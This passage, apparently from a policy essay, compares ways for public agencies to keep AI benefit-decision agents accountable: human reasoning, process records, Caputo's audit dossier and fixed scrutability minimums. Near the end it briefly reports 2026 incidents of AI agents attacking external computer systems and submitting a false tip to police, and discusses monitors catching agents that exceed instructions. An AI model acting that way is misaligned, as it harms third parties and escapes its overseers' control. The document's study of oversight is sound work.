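The test's weakness is that it rewards convincing drafts. If an old fraud allegation made the agent stop the payment, but its draft discussed only the $900, the senior official might well choose that draft. The scholars could answer that a caseworker's draft can also leave out the real reason. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect honesty only from machines, but the agency can rerun the agent without the allegation, which it can't do with a caseworker.

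Philosophers have had a broader version of this argument. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that regulators risk holding algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. In their view, people justify their actions by citing beliefs, aims and reasons, so explanations of decision tools should work at the same level. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2021 that a double standard is justified in some situations, including some in automated transport.

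Holding AI to a stricter standard than people is easier to defend for testing than for explanation. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake in every office, whereas a prejudiced caseworker affects only the claims on their desk. It is also easy to test a model thousands of times, so it is fair to require more testing of models than of people.

Cofone combines the two positions in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*. He argues that agencies using AI must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions, but that AI sometimes makes this harder. His example is a self-learning algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims.

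For the stopped payment, the claimant should get an equally good letter whether a person or the agent made the decision, and the agency should test the agent's letters more thoroughly. An equal standard would protect her less well in a fraud referral, because her lawyer could question in court a caseworker who wrote the referral but could not question the agent in the same way.

### A human who does the reasoning

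Pasquale would often require a person to work out and state the reasons, with an exception only for decisions that are both simple and low-stakes. He rejects the comparison of generative AI to a law clerk who drafts memos for a judge, because a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced. He adds that even a good clerk can't take over the decision-maker's duty to consider a person's arguments, as the *Tickner* case shows. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues support him on one point, since they think the law requires reasons mainly to restrain human judgement.

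A busy official may, however, sign whatever the AI writes. Pasquale discusses the law professor Adam Samaha, who thinks rubber-stamping is sometimes a tolerable response to too much work. Samaha considers "thoughtfulness audits" but doubts that anyone could easily define or verify real thought. Spatola (2026) notes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* that American policymakers are making human review their default safeguard.

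Pasquale answers that courts in Britain and Australia can already strike down a decision if an official over-relied on technology and did not use their own discretion. American law has no such doctrine, so legislators there would have to act. Caputo suggests exposing the worst cases with evidence that an official approves recommendations faster than anyone could read them or never overrules the system. For the most serious decisions, he would have officials write their own justification instead of clicking "approve".

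The staff time required depends on the number of decisions. If the agency stops 400 payments a month and a caseworker spends 30 minutes on each, the work takes 200 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. If the agency cuts 40,000 payments by $10 each, the same review would take 20,000 hours. For the small cuts, it would make more sense for officials to review the policy carefully once and for staff to handle the appeals.

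Pasquale's argument is most convincing for the fraud referral. The official would read the claimant's own account and explain why the evidence suggests a lie rather than a mistake, ideally before seeing the agent's draft. A named person would then have to defend the accusation, though this doesn't guarantee a good decision.

### Keep records of the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, think that explanations of models often miss the source of problems, many of which begin with a system's purpose, the assumptions behind it or the way staff use it. They propose "reviewability", which means keeping suitable records at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects, so that reviewers can examine both a single decision and the process that produced it. The idea comes from English administrative law, which treats decision-making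 as a process that starts before the decision itself.

They also think explanations put too much of the burden on the people affected. A claimant usually can't refuse to deal with the agency's system, and has no reason to want to learn how machine learning works.

For the stopped payment, the most useful record might be the minutes of a meeting where a manager decided to count every regular transfer as income. The chain of thought would not contain this. For the fraud referral, the most useful record might be an email showing that investigators had dismissed the old allegation but nobody had removed it from the agent's data.

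Agencies often fail to keep such records because nobody realises they will matter, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". But too many records can also obscure what happened, either because an agency deliberately buries the important ones or because it gives reviewers information they can't use. A partial record can also mislead reviewers about the stage at which the fault occurred. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want agencies to choose records to suit the people who will review them. This is sensible but difficult, because the agency has to predict what a future investigator will ask.

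Records also won't help someone whose payment was stopped and whose rent is due on Friday unless a reviewer has the time to read them and the power to restore the payment.

### Caputo's offer to agencies

Caputo tries to give agencies a reason to do this work. His Model and System Dossier would be part of the official record for any AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would cover:

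- what the system does, and how often staff overrule it in practice;
- where its data came from, and what is missing;
- how accurate it is for different groups of people;
- which weaknesses stress tests revealed, and why the agency used it anyway;
- how the agency monitors it, and what has changed over time;
- what explanations it can produce, and their known limits;
- who is responsible for it, and what the supplier keeps secret.

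The dossier should be "scaled to the stakes", so software that recommends refusing disability benefits would need extensive documentation, while software that sorts the post would not. Caputo would also have a central government office review the systems with the greatest impact.

An agency could undermine its own dossier by quietly replacing the model. Caputo's "material-model-change trigger" is meant to prevent this. It would apply when an update significantly changes the results, the factors behind them, the groups affected or the system's basic design.

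Suppose an update raises the share of claims that the benefits agent stops from 2% to 2.6%. Across 400,000 claims, 2,400 more people would lose a payment. If the agency had set its threshold at half a percentage point, it would have to act. But if it compared only the totals, it would not notice an update that left the share at 2% while making the agent start counting family gifts and miss some undeclared wages.

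Caputo is not entirely clear about what the agency must do next. He says it should update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects, which is less work than asking the public to comment on a new rule. But he says that a material change in effect amends the rule, so the usual process for amending rules should apply. He may mean that only the largest changes need the full process, since he wants the requirements to grow with the significance of the change.

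Under Caputo's proposal, an agency that did all this would receive "deference to audit". American courts have often deferred to agencies because of their expertise. Here, a court would ask whether the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had someone independent verify that it met the standards. If so, the court would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. People challenging a decision could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors had missed, but not by just asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

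This depends heavily on the auditors. Caputo would combine the agency's own audit staff with outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, and admits that these would need more technical expertise. He also warns that if the cost of auditing rises as fast as the complexity of the models, the dossier will become one more layer of paperwork.

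### Can an audit answer one person's complaint?

The auditor who rechecked 500 stopped payments found mistakes in 6% of them, but in 30% of those involving money from relatives. A court that saw only the overall figure might assume a 94% chance that the agency was right about the claimant. If the claimant's case involved money from relatives, the chance would be 70%.

Although an audit is good evidence about the agent, it is fairly weak evidence about any one claim. Neither number is enough to establish whether her $900 was a loan. To find out, someone has to look at her messages and listen to her.

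Besides audits, Caputo wants AI to write individual letters that tell people what evidence was missing and how to appeal. His example is a disability claimant who learns which jobs the agency thinks they could still do and what they would have to prove to win. The letter must give the actual reasons.

A court might defer too much to a good audit. It could reasonably accept that the agent reads bank statements accurately and still decide that this transfer was a loan. But if judges treated the audit as refuting the claimant's evidence, she would have to find a fault in the whole system to win back her payment, which few people could afford to do.

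An audit can do more for other people in her position. If she wins and the auditors find the same mistake in other claims, the agency can correct them all. Caputo thinks cancelling every decision a faulty system has made could overwhelm an agency and leave millions of people waiting. A court could instead order the agency to redo only the claims involving relatives.

A good audit should count for even less in the individual case when the decision is a fraud referral, because someone accused of lying should not have to respond with statistics about other claimants.

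### A minimum for every system

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capabilities "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability", meaning people's ability to examine and understand what AI systems do. They begin with the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked external computer systems. In one of their examples, which is especially relevant to a benefits agency, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

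One way to apply their principle would be to set a fixed minimum that every system must meet before anyone may use it. A sliding scale instead requires more as the stakes rise, and can require almost nothing when they are low. It also lets a developer argue that a more useful model deserves some leeway, which a fixed minimum rules out.

Suppose an agency requires its monitors to catch at least 90% of the cases in which testers make the agent exceed its instructions. It has to choose between two models, with these invented results:

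| | Wrong decisions | Violations that monitors catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current model | 4% | 93% |
| New model | 2% | 70% |

The fixed minimum excludes the new model, which means 8,000 more mistakes across 400,000 decisions. The people harmed by those mistakes might reasonably ask what they got in return. Defenders of the minimum would answer that the 2% figure comes from tests, and that an agency that can't monitor a model well may not notice when it starts to behave differently. This argument is stronger for the fraud referral than for a payment that the agency can quickly restore.

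Another advantage of a fixed minimum is that it doesn't depend on anyone judging the stakes correctly. The agency may rate the agent's reminders as harmless, but the same agent might be able to message the police. If every action has to leave a record that monitors can follow, a mistake in the rating does less damage.

The minimum may also be easier to set early. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, disclosure, the usual remedy, does not work against the strongest forms of opacity. A court can't order a company to reveal reasoning that nobody understands, as it could with a trade secret.

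### What would still depend on the stakes?

| View | Main protection | What the stakes would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rudin | A readable model | Whether the agency may use a black box |
| London | Proven accuracy | Possibly the amount of testing, but not the explanation |
| Equal standard | The same legal reasons that a person would give | Whatever they change under existing law |
| Pasquale | A human who reasons | Whether a simple decision can do without one |
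| Cobbe and colleagues | Records of the whole process | Possibly which records the agency keeps |
| Caputo | Audited systems | The size of the dossier and the level of outside review |
| Fixed minimum | Enough scrutability before any use | Nothing, up to the minimum |

London comes closest to rejecting the idea that higher stakes call for more explanation. He argues that high stakes make accuracy more valuable, so they can be a reason to choose a more accurate system that is harder to explain. A fixed minimum would apply whatever the stakes, but a legislature could add stricter duties above it for higher-stakes decisions. Supporters of an equal standard for AI and people reject a special scale for AI, but they would keep any scale the law already applies to people, such as Canada's rule that reasons must reflect the stakes.

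Rudin, Pasquale and Caputo agree that serious decisions need more protection but disagree about what kind. Their proposals are largely compatible. For a fraud referral, for example, an agency could use readable rules to select the file, have an official write the reasons and audit a sample of the results. The sharpest conflict is over the new model that makes half as many mistakes but is harder to monitor. London's argument supports using it, but a fixed minimum would forbid it.
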